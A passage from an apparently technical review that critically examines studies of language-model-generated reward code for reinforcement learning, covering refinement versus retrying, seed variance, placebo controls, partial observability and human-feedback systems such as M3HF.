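The DoorKey result is almost exactly what chance predicts. If a program either works or fails, and works 58.3% of the time, then at least one of three will work with probability

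1 − (1 − 0.583)³ = 0.93,

and the observed rate was 92.3%. So for this task, a user who can recognise a good program doesn't need any feedback beyond a probe score. Wang and colleagues also tried a small Eureka-style search with four model calls and the same training budget, and it had a higher average than their own system on both tasks.

The last control added a complete description of the interface to the prompt for the first draft, along with some general design advice, including a warning against repeated rewards. This alone raised Haiku's one-shot average by 21 points on each task. It also eliminated the misunderstandings that an automatic check could detect, such as the use of undocumented fields and invalid action numbers. This suggests that one of the two common faults, misunderstanding the interface, was largely due to incomplete documentation.

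### Six comparisons with ten seeds

Wang and colleagues tested refinement again with three models, using the full prompt in both conditions. Each pair of runs started from the same program and training seed, so they differed only in whether the model then revised the program.

| Model | Task | One-shot | Refined | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
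| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

Six comparisons give six chances of a false positive, so the researchers used the Holm correction. It multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, and so on. After this correction, none of the differences was significant.

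This test could hardly have detected an effect of refinement, so the result does not show that there is none. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four of the ten pairs improved and six tied. If refinement did nothing and each change was equally likely to go up or down, all four changes would go the same way with probability 2/2⁴ = 0.125. Multiplying by six gives 0.75. With only four changed pairs, no result could have been significant, however large the gains were. A significant result would have required at least eight of the ten pairs to change.

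Strong first drafts make this worse, since a program that already works leaves nothing to improve. The four Opus 5 programs that did improve gained 39 points on average, which would matter a lot to anyone using one of them. I think refinement probably repairs some bad programs. But the data are compatible with a 40-point loss for Haiku on KeyCorridor, so they can't support a claim that refinement helps in general.

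The language model calls for this experiment cost an estimated $9.49, so the cost of generating programs does not justify stopping at ten seeds.

### An accidental placebo

The least reliable result in the study is the 86.7% for KeyCorridor. Wang and colleagues tested their system by removing one warning at a time, with three seeds for each version. The success rate on KeyCorridor was 71% with the plateau warning and 18% without it. But that warning never fires in a 500-episode probe, so removing it changes nothing, and the 53-point drop is entirely due to chance.

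Other tests in the paper also reran the system with its default settings or changed only the threshold of the inactive warning, so they amount to repeats of the same experiment. The eight repeats on KeyCorridor, with three to five seeds each, had success rates of 18%, 35%, 40%, 53%, 55%, 69%, 71% and 100%. Their average of about 55% is roughly what a one-shot program achieved with either longer training or a fuller prompt. The seven repeats on DoorKey ranged from 66% to 100% and averaged 89%. The DoorKey gain over the original one-shot prompt therefore looks real, but the KeyCorridor gain may be much smaller than the headline comparison suggests.

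This also weakens some of the paper's advice. Removing the reward-hacking warning raised KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, and the researchers' explanation is that the warning had raised false alarms that prompted unnecessary revisions. That may be right, but the 29-point change is well within the range of changes the placebo produced.

### The program or the training run

A score can vary because the model wrote a different program or because the same program had a different training run. For a randomly chosen program f with score J, the two sources add up:

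Var(J) = Var(average score of f) + average of Var(score of f when retrained).

Better programs should help if the first term is large. If the second is large, rewriting a program after one bad run may be a response to bad luck.

To estimate the split, Wang and colleagues trained all 25 combinations of five programs and five training seeds on each of four tasks. Two of the tasks, Reacher (an arm with two joints) and the one-legged Hopper, involve continuous movement. Brackets show 95% intervals.

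| Task | Which program | Which seed | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

The seed column can understate the role of luck, because it counts only seeds that are good or bad for every program. If one program succeeds with the first seed and fails with the second, while another program does the opposite, that variation goes into the last column. Luck therefore still affects the KeyCorridor results a lot, despite the 0% in the seed column.

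On DoorKey, a bad program does badly with every seed, so a short probe is a good guide to a program's quality, and both refinement and selection can work. On Hopper, the choice among these five programs seems to have mattered little, so a search that trains each program once and keeps the highest score would mostly be picking lucky runs. Retraining the winner, as Ma and colleagues did, guards against this. But with only five programs per task, most of these intervals are too wide to rank the sources of variation, and only the DoorKey result is reasonably firm.

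### A false alarm in locomotion

The warnings caused a different problem on Hopper and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. These tasks have no finish line, so the code recorded every episode as unsuccessful even when returns were high (typically around 2,000 on HalfCheetah). That combination triggers the reward-hacking warning, so the warning appeared in every round. Haiku responded by removing useful terms from rewards that had nothing wrong with them.

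The researchers replaced this check with one that compares the first and second halves of the probe. It warns the model if the return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. These are the average returns:

| Condition | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Default reward | 1,864 | 453 |
| One-shot | 2,190 | 485 |
| Refined, with the false alarm | 2,040 | 525 |
| Refined, with the new check | 2,215 | 472 |
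| Default reward, 600 extra episodes | – | 882 |

The code changes show that the alarm misled the model, but the damage to the scores is hard to see. On Hopper, the version with the false alarm did slightly better than the repaired one, and the differences between the first four rows are small compared with the variation between runs. The larger gain on Hopper came from more training. An extra 600 episodes, the same number that the probes use, nearly doubled the return with the default reward. A study that compared refinement only with the standard training run would not have shown this.

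### Removing the event descriptions

The reward programs for MiniGrid can read a field that describes in words what has just happened, such as the agent opening a door. This seems like a big advantage, since a program could give a bonus whenever the right phrase appears. Wang and colleagues removed the field from both the prompt and the running environment and repeated the search with five seeds.

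Removing the descriptions made no real difference on DoorKey. On KeyCorridor, the average success rate rose from 55.2% to 86.8%, but this could be chance, since Haiku wrote new programs for each condition and the placebo produced larger changes. The safer conclusion is that the programs did not need the descriptions. They could still read the agent's position and what it was carrying, which is enough to detect that it has picked up the key. The test removed only a summary of the state and left many of the underlying facts, so it can't show how the method would do without those facts.

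### The same controls for human feedback

None of the studies with people in the loop has a full set of these controls.

| Study | Closest comparison | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, cube stacking | The same programs before any comments | Two revisions without comments; a first prompt that already contains the comments |
| Ma and colleagues, humanoid running | The best automatic reward, chosen for speed | Four revisions after a generic request to do better |
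| Yu and colleagues, five benchmark tasks | As many programs without feedback, from an older model | The same model; "good" and "bad" labels assigned at random |
| Hazra and colleagues, driving | An automatic version of the same search | Human rankings without comments; comments without human rankings |

Plain retrying could explain the cube-stacking results, but this is not very likely. All three programs written with an example failed at first, then worked after comments. If half of all fresh drafts would have worked, three failures, each followed by a success within two tries, would happen about once in 19 experiments. A much better explanation than retrying is that the comments supplied information the prompt lacked. If Xie and colleagues had specified at the start which way up the ant should lie, the first draft might have done just as well. The comment would still have been useful,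 but for the missing fact it supplied rather than for the process of revision.

Yu and colleagues have the best control for the number of attempts, since their no-feedback searches generated as many programs as ICPL did. But those searches lacked the training statistics that ICPL gives the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choices. Assigning the labels at random while keeping the statistics would do that. In the simulated trials, they also compared ICPL with a version of Eureka that generated six programs per round and received the true scores. The two performed about equally well, so the exact scores seem to add little once the model is told which program was best. In both systems, though, a script picked that program using the true score, so the comparison doesn't show how much a good choice matters.

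The researchers' scoring also makes the effect of real choices hard to judge, because it takes the best of five searches, and therefore the best of 150 training runs. By this measure, the gain from real choices was smaller than one standard deviation of the no-feedback searches on all five tasks, including the three on which the researchers report an improvement. On the ant task, for example, the gain was 1.8 and the standard deviation was 2.35.

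In the same figures, the standard deviations are a better argument for feedback. With real choices, the standard deviation for the ant was only 0.37, and it also fell for the other four tasks. If the best search scores about the same in both conditions but the others score much closer to it with real choices, the typical search has probably improved. That matters far more than the best of five to someone who runs a single search. The change of model between the two conditions could also explain this, so the experiment needs to be repeated with one model and the average reported.

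Nobody has tried replacing human feedback with a fixed list of faults. Many comments about walking robots are predictable: keep the torso upright, use both legs, don't hop. In REvolve, judges already tick comments from a prepared list, so putting the whole list in the first prompt would be an easy test. If that recovered most of the gain, as the fixed list did on MiniGrid, people's time would be better spent on faults missing from the list.

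## What the reward code must be able to read

A comment can improve a reward program only if the program can measure what the comment is about. In the cabinet example from Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 can act on the comment "use the door handles" because the environment exposes the handle. If it exposed only the door's angle, nobody could turn the comment into code, however clear it was.

### The assumption behind the early systems

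In Text2Reward, Xie and colleagues explicitly assume that observations and actions are already variables, so the reward code "does not need to handle perception" and only does calculations with named variables and functions. Something else has to find an object, such as a cube, and work out its pose.

Ma and colleagues assume much the same for Eureka. The environment's source code must expose the state and action variables, or an interface can supply them if the code is unavailable. They call this requirement "easy to satisfy". It is easy in a simulator, because the physics engine has to store every position and speed to calculate the next step, but no such record exists for a real kitchen.

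The reward code can have access to variables that the agent does not observe. For example, Eureka's simulated humanoid observes the height of its torso but not the torso's location on the ground. The reward code can read the torso's full position and the target's location because the code that computes the observation takes both as inputs.

Reward code can express some corrections only through a proxy, because the environment has no variable for what the person cares about. Xie and colleagues prefer that the robot pull the handle because this is less likely to damage the furniture and the robot, but their environment has no variable for damage. The program can reward the robot for gripping the handle, but a robot that wrenches the handle off would still receive that reward. People may generally know which variables matter, as Ma and colleagues suggest, but that knowledge helps only if the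 environment exposes those variables.

### Who can read a variable

"Partially observable" can describe three quite different situations:

| Situation | Example with the stacking arm | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The reward code can read the variable but the agent cannot | The simulator records whether the fingers hold the cube, while the gripper blocks the agent's camera | Often workable |
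| Neither can read it | A real arm trains with one camera, and no sensor detects the grip | The reward is wrong in some states |
| Sensors have to estimate it | Software estimates the cube's pose from a depth image | Depends on how good the estimate is |

In tasks with several agents, the variable in question is often another agent's position.

### State that only the reward can read

A reward function normally runs only during training, so its code can use exact poses, contact forces and friction even if the finished robot will never measure them. This fits the standard definition of a partially observable problem, in which the reward depends on the state and the policy receives only observations.

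The training algorithm can use privileged state as well. Many algorithms train a critic to estimate future reward, then discard the critic after training. In an asymmetric actor-critic, the critic reads the state but the policy does not. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) explains why this can speed up learning. An agent can't store everything it has observed, so it keeps a summary, such as the last few observations. Two histories that point to different hidden states can produce the same summary, which is called aliasing. A critic that reads only the summary must then give both histories the same value.

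Lambrechts and colleagues derive an upper limit on the learning error for each kind of critic. The limit for the ordinary critic includes extra terms for aliasing that disappear when the critic also reads the state. The proof covers critics that are linear in their features, not the deep networks that most robots use. The best achievable policy is the same with either critic, so the benefit is faster learning.

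The critic doesn't need the whole state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) shows that the critic can use any signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy's updates, and proposes two ways to measure which signals are worth including. Other uses of privileged state are riskier. Lambrechts and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a critic can bias the updates if it reads the state but not the agent's history, and that imitating a policy that sees the full state can give a poor result. Such a policy never has to gather information before acting, so an agent that imitates it doesn't learn to do so.

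Even a perfect reward can't make up for observations that leave out what the agent needs. Suppose the reward penalises a robot arm for squeezing a cube harder than necessary, but the agent controlling the arm can't tell slippery cubes from rough ones. The agent will learn one compromise grip for all of them, even though the reward is correct for every cube.

### State that sensors have to estimate

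In Text2Reward, Xie and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to pick up and stack cubes, using exact poses, and then tested it on a real Franka Panda arm. The reward code no longer ran on the real arm, but the policy still needed the cubes' poses as inputs. The researchers used the Segment Anything Model, an image-recognition system, to outline each object in the camera image. They combined each outline with depth-camera measurements to get a set of surface points, and estimated the object's pose from those points. The set was incomplete because the camera captured only the near side of each cube.

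Xie and colleagues also needed some calibration, and they added random noise in simulation so the policy would tolerate errors. The policies worked on the real arm, though the evidence is video rather than a success rate. Two cubes on a table are also about the easiest case for pose estimation. A crumpled towel would be harder because it has no single pose to estimate.

If the reward code also had to run on the real arm, for example to continue training there, estimation errors would affect some parts of the reward much more than others. In the stacking program described earlier, the reward for approaching the cube is 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance in metres. At a distance of 10 centimetres, an error of one centimetre changes this reward by about 0.04. The success check either passes or fails, so the same error could change the reward from 1 or less to 5, or back.

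Some simulated inputs have no good real substitute. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a paper on moving driving policies from simulation to real cars, points out that many policies trained in simulation take a perfect overhead map of the road and traffic as input. No sensor on a car can produce this map, so the policy can't be moved directly to a real vehicle, however good its reward was.

The form of the estimated state also matters when a language model writes the code. Patel, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation*, gave GPT-4o a photo of a scene with numbered points marked on the objects. GPT-4o wrote Python code to calculate where the points should end up, for example to put a shoe on a rack, and a fixed formula turned those targets into a reward. The robot trained in a simulated copy of the scene, then did the task in the real world while cameras tracked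 the object's pose.

For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote code that used positions and rotation angles directly, and people wrote rewards in both forms. These are average scores over four tasks with shoes and books, where 1 is the maximum:

| Who specified the reward | Form of the state | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Points | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| People | Positions and angles | 0.89 | 0.75 |
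| GPT-4o | Points | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | Positions and angles | 0.32 | 0.25 |

People did equally well with both forms, so positions and angles were enough to specify these tasks. GPT-4o did much worse with positions and angles. One likely reason is that three-dimensional rotations are harder to reason about than "move point 5 to point 14". The points also mark the ends of each object, which gives its size, information that positions and angles lack. Patel and colleagues did not test which of these explains the gap.

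### What an ambiguous observation costs

The hardest case is a variable that neither the reward code nor the agent can read. (The event descriptions that Wang and colleagues removed from their grid worlds were not such a case, because the programs could still read the underlying facts.)

Suppose the arm trains in the real world with one camera, and the gripper blocks the camera's view of the cube. In state s₁ the fingers hold the cube, and in state s₂ the cube sits loosely between them. Both states give the same observation o, which consists of the image and the joint readings. The true reward for an action a is R(s₁, a) = 1 and R(s₂, a) = 0. A program that reads only o and a must return the same reward in both states, so it is wrong in at least one of them, and a better language model or another round of comments can't change this.

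Some values of c are still better than others. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(R − c)² | o, a] = Var(R | o, a) + (E[R | o, a] − c)².

The first part doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero when c = E[R | o, a]. So the best substitute for the true reward is its average over the states that o might represent, and the remaining error is the variance. If the fingers hold the cube in 80% of the cases where the agent observes o and takes a, the best substitute is 0.8 and the remaining error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

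The 80% depends on the policy. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, write the averaged reward as

R(o, a) = Σ R(s, a) · Pr(s | o),

where the sum covers all states s. Pr(s | o) is the share of the agent's visits to o in which the true state is s, with later visits discounted. (This form assumes that the agent chooses its action from o alone.) A policy that grasps carefully produces one set of shares, and a careless policy produces another.

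For the policy that produced the shares, the substitute gives the correct expected return, because the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. But training changes the policy. A fixed program that gives 0.8 whenever the view is blocked gives the same reward for holding the cube as for merely hiding it, and hiding it is easier. Suppose that the policy drifts towards hiding until the fingers hold the cube in only 10% of these cases:

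| Policy | Fingers hold the cube | Best substitute | Reward in the fixed program | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When someone wrote the program | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| After more training | 10% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.58 |

The program hasn't changed, but its error has more than tripled. The total reward doesn't show the problem, because the policy still collects 0.8 at every such step.

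Recalculating the average as the policy changes requires finding out the true state in at least some of the rollouts. The new reward of 0.1 would make blocking the view less attractive, but holding and hiding would still receive the same reward. Lang and colleagues' evaluators, who see only part of each run, similarly average over hidden states, but they weight each state by how likely they believe it is.

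### When memory helps

A reward program can also use earlier observations. If h is the full history, including the current observation, then on average

E[Var(R | h, a)] ≤ E[Var(R | o, a)],

so using the history never makes the best possible error worse. It reduces the error only if something in the history helps to tell the states apart.

Allen and colleagues use a T-shaped maze as an example. The agent starts on a blue or red square, walks down a corridor, and has to turn up or down at the end. The starting colour determines which way is right, but the junction looks the same in both cases, so an observer who sees only the junction knows only that going up is right half the time. Remembering the starting colour removes this uncertainty.

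Some rewards depend on the order of events. In *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an agent earns a reward for sitting on a sofa only if it has already been to the toilet. If it sits down too early, the episode ends with no reward. A reward program can handle this with a single flag if it has somewhere to store it. The programs in Wang and colleagues' grid worlds have such a memory. Eureka's programs can read only the variables that the environment supplies, so they can use a past value only if the environment stores it, as the humanoid's environment does with the previous distance to the target.

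The agent needs memory too. If the reward depends on the toilet visit and the policy has no memory of it, the same action in the same place will sometimes earn a reward and sometimes end the episode, with nothing in the agent's observations to distinguish the two cases.

Later observations can also show whether the grasp succeeded. Once the gripper rises, the camera image can show whether the cube is still on the table. A program could wait for that image before it gives the reward for grasping. The reward is then accurate but delayed, which makes learning harder.

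Memory doesn't help if nothing the agent has observed depends on the hidden variable. For example, no sequence of photos shows how much a sealed box weighs, so the robot would have to lift it to find out.

Allen and colleagues also propose a test for whether an agent needs memory. It estimates the value of each observation in two ways. One averages the returns that followed the observation. The other adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next observation, which assumes that nothing before the current observation matters. They prove that the two estimates always agree in fully observable problems and almost always differ in a broad class of partially observable ones. The test can therefore reveal that the agent's observations are inadequate. But because it uses the rewards the agent received, it can't detect that the reward code has left out something its author cares about.

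Sometimes a better measurement is available but has a drawback. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies problems in which the agent sees its reward only when a monitor, such as a measuring device or a human expert, is active. In one example, the agent can turn on monitoring by pressing a button, but it loses reward while monitoring is on. The best policy is to go to the goal without pressing the button, because reaching the goal counts even when it isn't measured. A real robot arm could similarly train in a laboratory with force sensors on its fingers, then work elsewhere without them.

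### Searching for observations and rewards together

Eureka and Text2Reward change the reward and leave the agent's observations fixed. LIMEN, the system presented in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026), has Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a Python function for each. One converts the simulator's state into a list of up to 512 numbers for the agent to observe, and the other calculates the reward.

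LIMEN trains policies on each pair of functions with three random seeds and scores the pair by how often the policies succeed. It keeps good pairs in an archive, sorted by the length of the observation and the complexity of the reward code so that different designs survive. It then picks a pair from the archive and prompts Claude to improve it, giving Claude the pair's score, other successful programs and recent failures. Each search tries 30 pairs.

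For comparison, Jaswal and colleagues also ran searches that changed only the observation or only the reward. They retrained the best candidate from each search with ten seeds. In the medium grid world, the agent must put a pyramid next to a square. In the hard grid world, it must find an object in a four-room building and carry it to another object. The robot arm must follow a moving target to within two centimetres.

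| Task | Default observation, sparse reward | New observation only | New reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium grid world | 9% | 99% | 19% | 99% |
| Hard grid world | 7% | 33% | 1% | 85% |
| Arm tracking | 0% | 0% | 70% | 45% |

The grid worlds show how badly a reward can work when it depends on state the agent cannot see. The reward programs could read the whole grid, and the one for the medium task gave sensible bonuses for each stage. But by default the agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch, at most 49 of the 169 squares in the hard task. It may earn a reward for moving towards an object it has no way to locate.

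Jaswal and colleagues blame the default observation's lack of "structured relational information", such as the distance between two objects. That may be part of the reason, but their new observations also contain facts that the agent couldn't see before. The generated code searches the entire grid for the pyramid and gives the agent its location. To measure how much the structure matters, they would have to have Claude calculate its features from the 7-by-7 patch alone.

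In the arm task, the default observation already contained enough information, and the problem was the sparse reward. Changing both the observation and reward functions worked less well than changing only the reward function, which Jaswal and colleagues attribute to unnecessarily complicated observations. In the easy grid-world task, the agent only had to pick up one object, but Claude produced an observation with 174 numbers.

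Searching over both the observation and reward functions was the only approach that didn't fail badly on any task, which is useful if nobody knows in advance which one is the problem. But it clearly beat both narrower searches only in the hard grid world, and that result came from the best of five searches. Two of the five found programs that scored 76% and 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%, so the average was under 35%. In the medium grid world, all five reached at least 87%.

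LIMEN also has a good control for the number of attempts. Jaswal and colleagues asked Claude for 30 independent pairs per task, with no feedback, and trained policies on each:

| Task | Average of 30 independent pairs | Best pair from LIMEN's search | Same pair, retrained with ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium grid world | 2.1% | 97% | 99% |
| Hard grid world | 0.8% | 76% | 85% |
| Robot dog keeping its balance | 21.5% | 55% | 48% |
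| Arm tracking | 10.9% | 67% | 45% |

Comparing an average with a maximum is unfair, but Jaswal and colleagues report that even the best of the 30 independent pairs fell far short of LIMEN's on every task. This is stronger evidence for refinement than most of the earlier studies provide, since both methods had 30 attempts. It doesn't show which part of the feedback helped, because the later prompts also contain general advice and examples of good programs. The arm's result dropped from 67% to 45% after retraining, which suggests that the search partly selected a lucky result.

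Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that LIMEN relies on privileged state, which may not be available in the real world. This is a bigger problem for observations than for rewards, because the agent still needs its observations after training. For instance, the robot dog's generated observation includes whether a push is happening and its exact force. An ordinary robot can measure its own tilt but has no sensor for the force of a push. The grid-world policies also take the previous reward as an input. If this is the generated reward, the agent needs the reward code, and the full grid state that the code reads, even after training.

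### Choosing and combining variables

Computing new features from the available variables can help learning, even though it adds no information. In *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write extra features for the agent to observe, along with a bonus reward based on them. (This is not the Wang behind the grid-world controls.) In a simple maze, the original state contains the coordinates of the agent and the target, and the model adds the distance between them. The agent could have worked out the distance itself, but providing it speeds up training. They report average gains of 29% in total reward on one set of simulated tasks and 30% in success rate on another, compared with the best existing methods.

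Features like these can't resolve an ambiguous observation. If f(o) is calculated from o, adding it leaves the remaining error, Var(R | o, a), unchanged. LIMEN could do more in the grid worlds only because its observation code read parts of the state that the agent had not seen.

When an environment exposes many variables, the model also has to decide which ones the reward should use. Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the term "reward observation space" for the selected variables and the calculations on them in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*. Their system runs a search of the same size as Eureka's, also with GPT-4. Eureka's prompt keeps only the latest winning program, so GPT-4 can't tell which variables earlier programs used. Heng and colleagues add a table that records, for each variable, how many programs have used it and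 how much it has contributed to success.

To calculate the contribution, the system divides each program's success rate equally among the variables it uses. If a program uses the cube's position, the goal's position and a finger's speed, and its policy succeeds 60% of the time, each variable gets 0.2. Programs that crash don't count. The prompt encourages GPT-4 to favour variables with high contributions and few uses.

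The system also separates the choice of variables from the calculations. In odd-numbered rounds, GPT-4 chooses different variables and receives only the first and last lines of the previous winner. In even-numbered rounds, it keeps the winner's variables and changes the formulas. If the winner's success rate is below a threshold, GPT-4 goes back to choosing variables.

A separate GPT-4 call rewrites the task description to match the success code. This could help with the two-handed door tasks, whose descriptions are muddled, but rewriting alone improved results only marginally.

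On 20 two-handed tasks, the system beat Eureka on nine, matched it on five and did slightly worse on six. This count alone is weak evidence of an improvement, because if each of the 15 untied tasks were a coin toss, the system would still win at least nine about 30% of the time.

The tests of individual parts are more encouraging. Adding the table raised the success rate on one door task from 0.37 to 0.59. Heng and colleagues attribute the six worse results to thresholds that were too high, which kept GPT-4 choosing variables when it should have been improving formulas. When they lowered the threshold on two of the six tasks, the system beat Eureka on both, 0.54 to 0.50 and 1.00 to 0.96. The margins are small, and they chose the new threshold after seeing the first results.

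Dividing the credit equally is crude. If a finger's speed was useless in the example above, it still gets as much credit as the cube's position, and this continues as long as the two appear together. Telling their contributions apart requires programs that use one without the other, which is a good reason to encourage the use of rarely used variables. The table also includes only variables that the environment already exposes. If success depends on something else, GPT-4 can try every combination in the table without finding a reward that captures it.

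## Several agents and missing positions

In tasks with several agents, the missing state variable is often a teammate's position. If two cooks in one kitchen each see only the squares nearby, they can easily go for the same onion, and a reward program limited to the same squares can't detect when this is about to happen.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several policies at once in a shared environment. Its rewards often depend on relations between agents, not on what each one does alone. In Level-Based Foraging, a benchmark on a 10-by-10 grid, two agents can pick up a piece of food only together. Suppose food A is 2 squares from the first agent and 7 from the second, while food B is 4 squares from both. The first agent should ignore food A, although it is closer, because the pair can meet at B sooner. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward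 Design*, measure the pair's distance from its goal as

D = min over foods f of max(d₁(f), d₂(f)),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two agents' distances to the food. Here D is 4. A program can calculate it only if it can read the positions of both agents and all the food.

Partial views cause more trouble in a team, because each agent's view leaves out different things. Credit for the team's success also has to be divided among the agents. Each agent's teammates are still learning too, so the behaviour it has adapted to keeps changing.

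### An onion and a hidden teammate

Suppose a kitchen has 7 by 7 squares and each cook sees only the 5-by-5 patch centred on its own square. One cook stands in column 2, an onion lies in column 4 of the same row, and a teammate in column 5 is walking towards the onion. The first cook can see only as far as column 4, so it sees the onion but not the teammate.

The designer wants a reward of −1 for going after an onion that a teammate is already approaching, and 0 for going after a free one. A program that reads only the cook's patch receives the same input in both cases and must return the same number. If a hidden teammate is approaching the onion 30% of the time, the best number is the average,

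0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0 = −0.3,

which is too mild when the teammate is there and too harsh when it isn't. As with the robot arm's blocked camera, the remaining squared error is the variance, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Then the teammate gets better at fetching onions and is on its way 80% of the time. The best number is now −0.8, but the program still returns −0.3, and its mean squared error rises to 0.41. To see how this affects the cook, suppose that the program also gives 0.5 for going after any onion:

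| Teammate is approaching | True average reward for going | Reward from the fixed program | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.2 | Go |
| 80% of the time | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 | 0.2 | Leave it |

The program was initially right on average, but it now rewards the wrong choice. The robot arm's reward became wrong because the arm's own policy changed, whereas the cook's reward becomes wrong even if the cook behaves as before. If someone corrects the number and the cook starts leaving onions alone, the teammate has more reason to fetch them, and the average may change again.

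### Human comments in a shared kitchen

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mainly test *M3HF*, a system that turns people's comments into rewards for a team, in a kitchen much like this one. (This is a different Wang from those behind the grid-world controls and the generated features.) Three cooks have to chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver the salad. The kitchen is a 7-by-7 grid, and each cook sees a 5-by-5 patch. The task's own reward gives 200 for a correct salad and 10 for each chopped vegetable, with penalties for wrong deliveries and for time.

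Training lasts about 25,000 episodes and pauses for feedback at most five times. At each pause, a person watches a video and writes a comment. A language model works out which cook each part of the comment is for, then picks a reward template and fills it in. The templates include the distance between two things, a bonus for a particular action, a bonus when an object reaches some status, and a penalty for time. If the comment is that one cook should be responsible for the onion, that cook's new reward is

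R = −(distance from the cook to the onion).

The system can assign a comment to the wrong cook. The paper illustrates this template with a comment about the red chef and gives the reward to agent 1. In the printed prompt, however, agent 1 wears green and agent 2 wears rose. If the system had followed both the example and the prompt, the wrong cook would have gone for the onion.

Each cook has a pool of reward functions, which at first contains only the task's own reward. When a new function is added, it gets a moderate weight and the weights of older ones shrink. The original reward still defines success, and the comments only help the cooks achieve it. After more training, the system checks whether the team's return on the original task has risen. If it has, the newest function gains a little weight, and otherwise it loses the same amount.

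The printed rule has a flaw: it also shrinks the weight of the original reward. With M functions in the pool, it multiplies the weight of function m by α^(M−m), so the original reward, which is the oldest function, loses weight fastest. With α = 0.8, chosen here for illustration, and no adjustments for performance, the original reward's share falls to 62% after one comment, 38% after two and about 5% after five. After five comments, a delivery adds only 10 to the cook's total. The newest function has a share of 22%, so if it penalizes distance to the onion, standing three squares away for 16 steps subtracts more than 10. The proof in the appendix uses a different rule, which shrinks only the newest function's weight, and relies on the original reward keeping a significant weight. The experiments may have used either rule.

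The reward programs in Wang and colleagues' paper most likely read one cook's local view, even though the paper's formulas are written in terms of s, the full state. The prompt is for a Python function of a single cook's own observation, a list of 32 numbers, and a cook observes only what lies within its patch.

The list has fixed places for the position of every vegetable, plate, knife and cook, and something has to fill those places when an object is out of view. The paper doesn't explain what, and it provides no code that would settle the question. There are several possibilities:

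- **Zeros.** The distance to an unseen onion becomes the distance to the corner square (0, 0). A cook at (4, 3) gets −5, and it can raise this to −4.2 by stepping towards the corner, wherever the onion is.
- **The last position seen.** The reward leads the cook to where the onion used to be, which works until someone moves it.
- **The true position.** The reward is correct, but the cook then observes more than the paper describes.

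The environment must store the last seen positions somewhere, because the cooks act through ready-made commands that use them. Get-Onion, for example, moves the cook to where it last saw the onion and, if the onion isn't there, to where the onion started. These commands do much of the navigation, so a bad distance reward may do less harm here than in a task where the agent chooses every step.

A comment such as "leave the onion if somebody else is closer" would be easy to turn into code, since the list has places for the other cooks' positions. If those places held zeros, the code would still run without an error, and the commenter, who has presumably watched the whole kitchen on video, would have no reason to suspect a problem. Unlike the person in the installer example from Lang and colleagues, who saw too little to judge the agent, the commenter sees enough, but the program that carries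 out the advice may not have the other cooks' positions.

**What the comments achieved.** The most detailed results are for a kitchen divided by a counter and a salad with three vegetables, averaged over three training seeds:

| Condition | Average return |
|---|---|
| Comments turned directly into rewards | 45.3 |
| Comments parsed by the language model, weights not adjusted | 68.7 |
| Full method | 102.7 |
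| One round of feedback at the start | 43.1 |

A flawless episode earns 230 minus 0.1 per step, so 102.7 is a little under half of what a fast team could earn. Parsing and weighting both seem to help. The last row is harder to interpret because the comments from a single round are both fewer and earlier. Giving the cooks all the later comments at the start would show whether the timing matters.

Another table in the paper gives 164.8 for the full method in the same kitchen with the same recipe. That figure comes from iteration 400 of 1,000. Wang and colleagues don't specify a point in training for the results above or explain the difference, but those results may come from an earlier point or be averages over a longer period. The four conditions are still comparable if the researchers measured them all in the same way, but it would be a mistake to compare 102.7 with returns from elsewhere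 in the paper.

The researchers also tested bad feedback by supplying a useless comment at each pause. For example, they commented that the cooks had completed two salads and had nothing to improve, although the video showed poor coordination. The team performed slightly worse than one trained without any comments. This is reassuring, but the example is a mild test because the comment, though false, contains no instruction to turn into a reward. Telling all three cooks to stay next to the onion would have been a much harder test, and would have steered the team for about 5,000 episodes before the system lowered the comment's weight.

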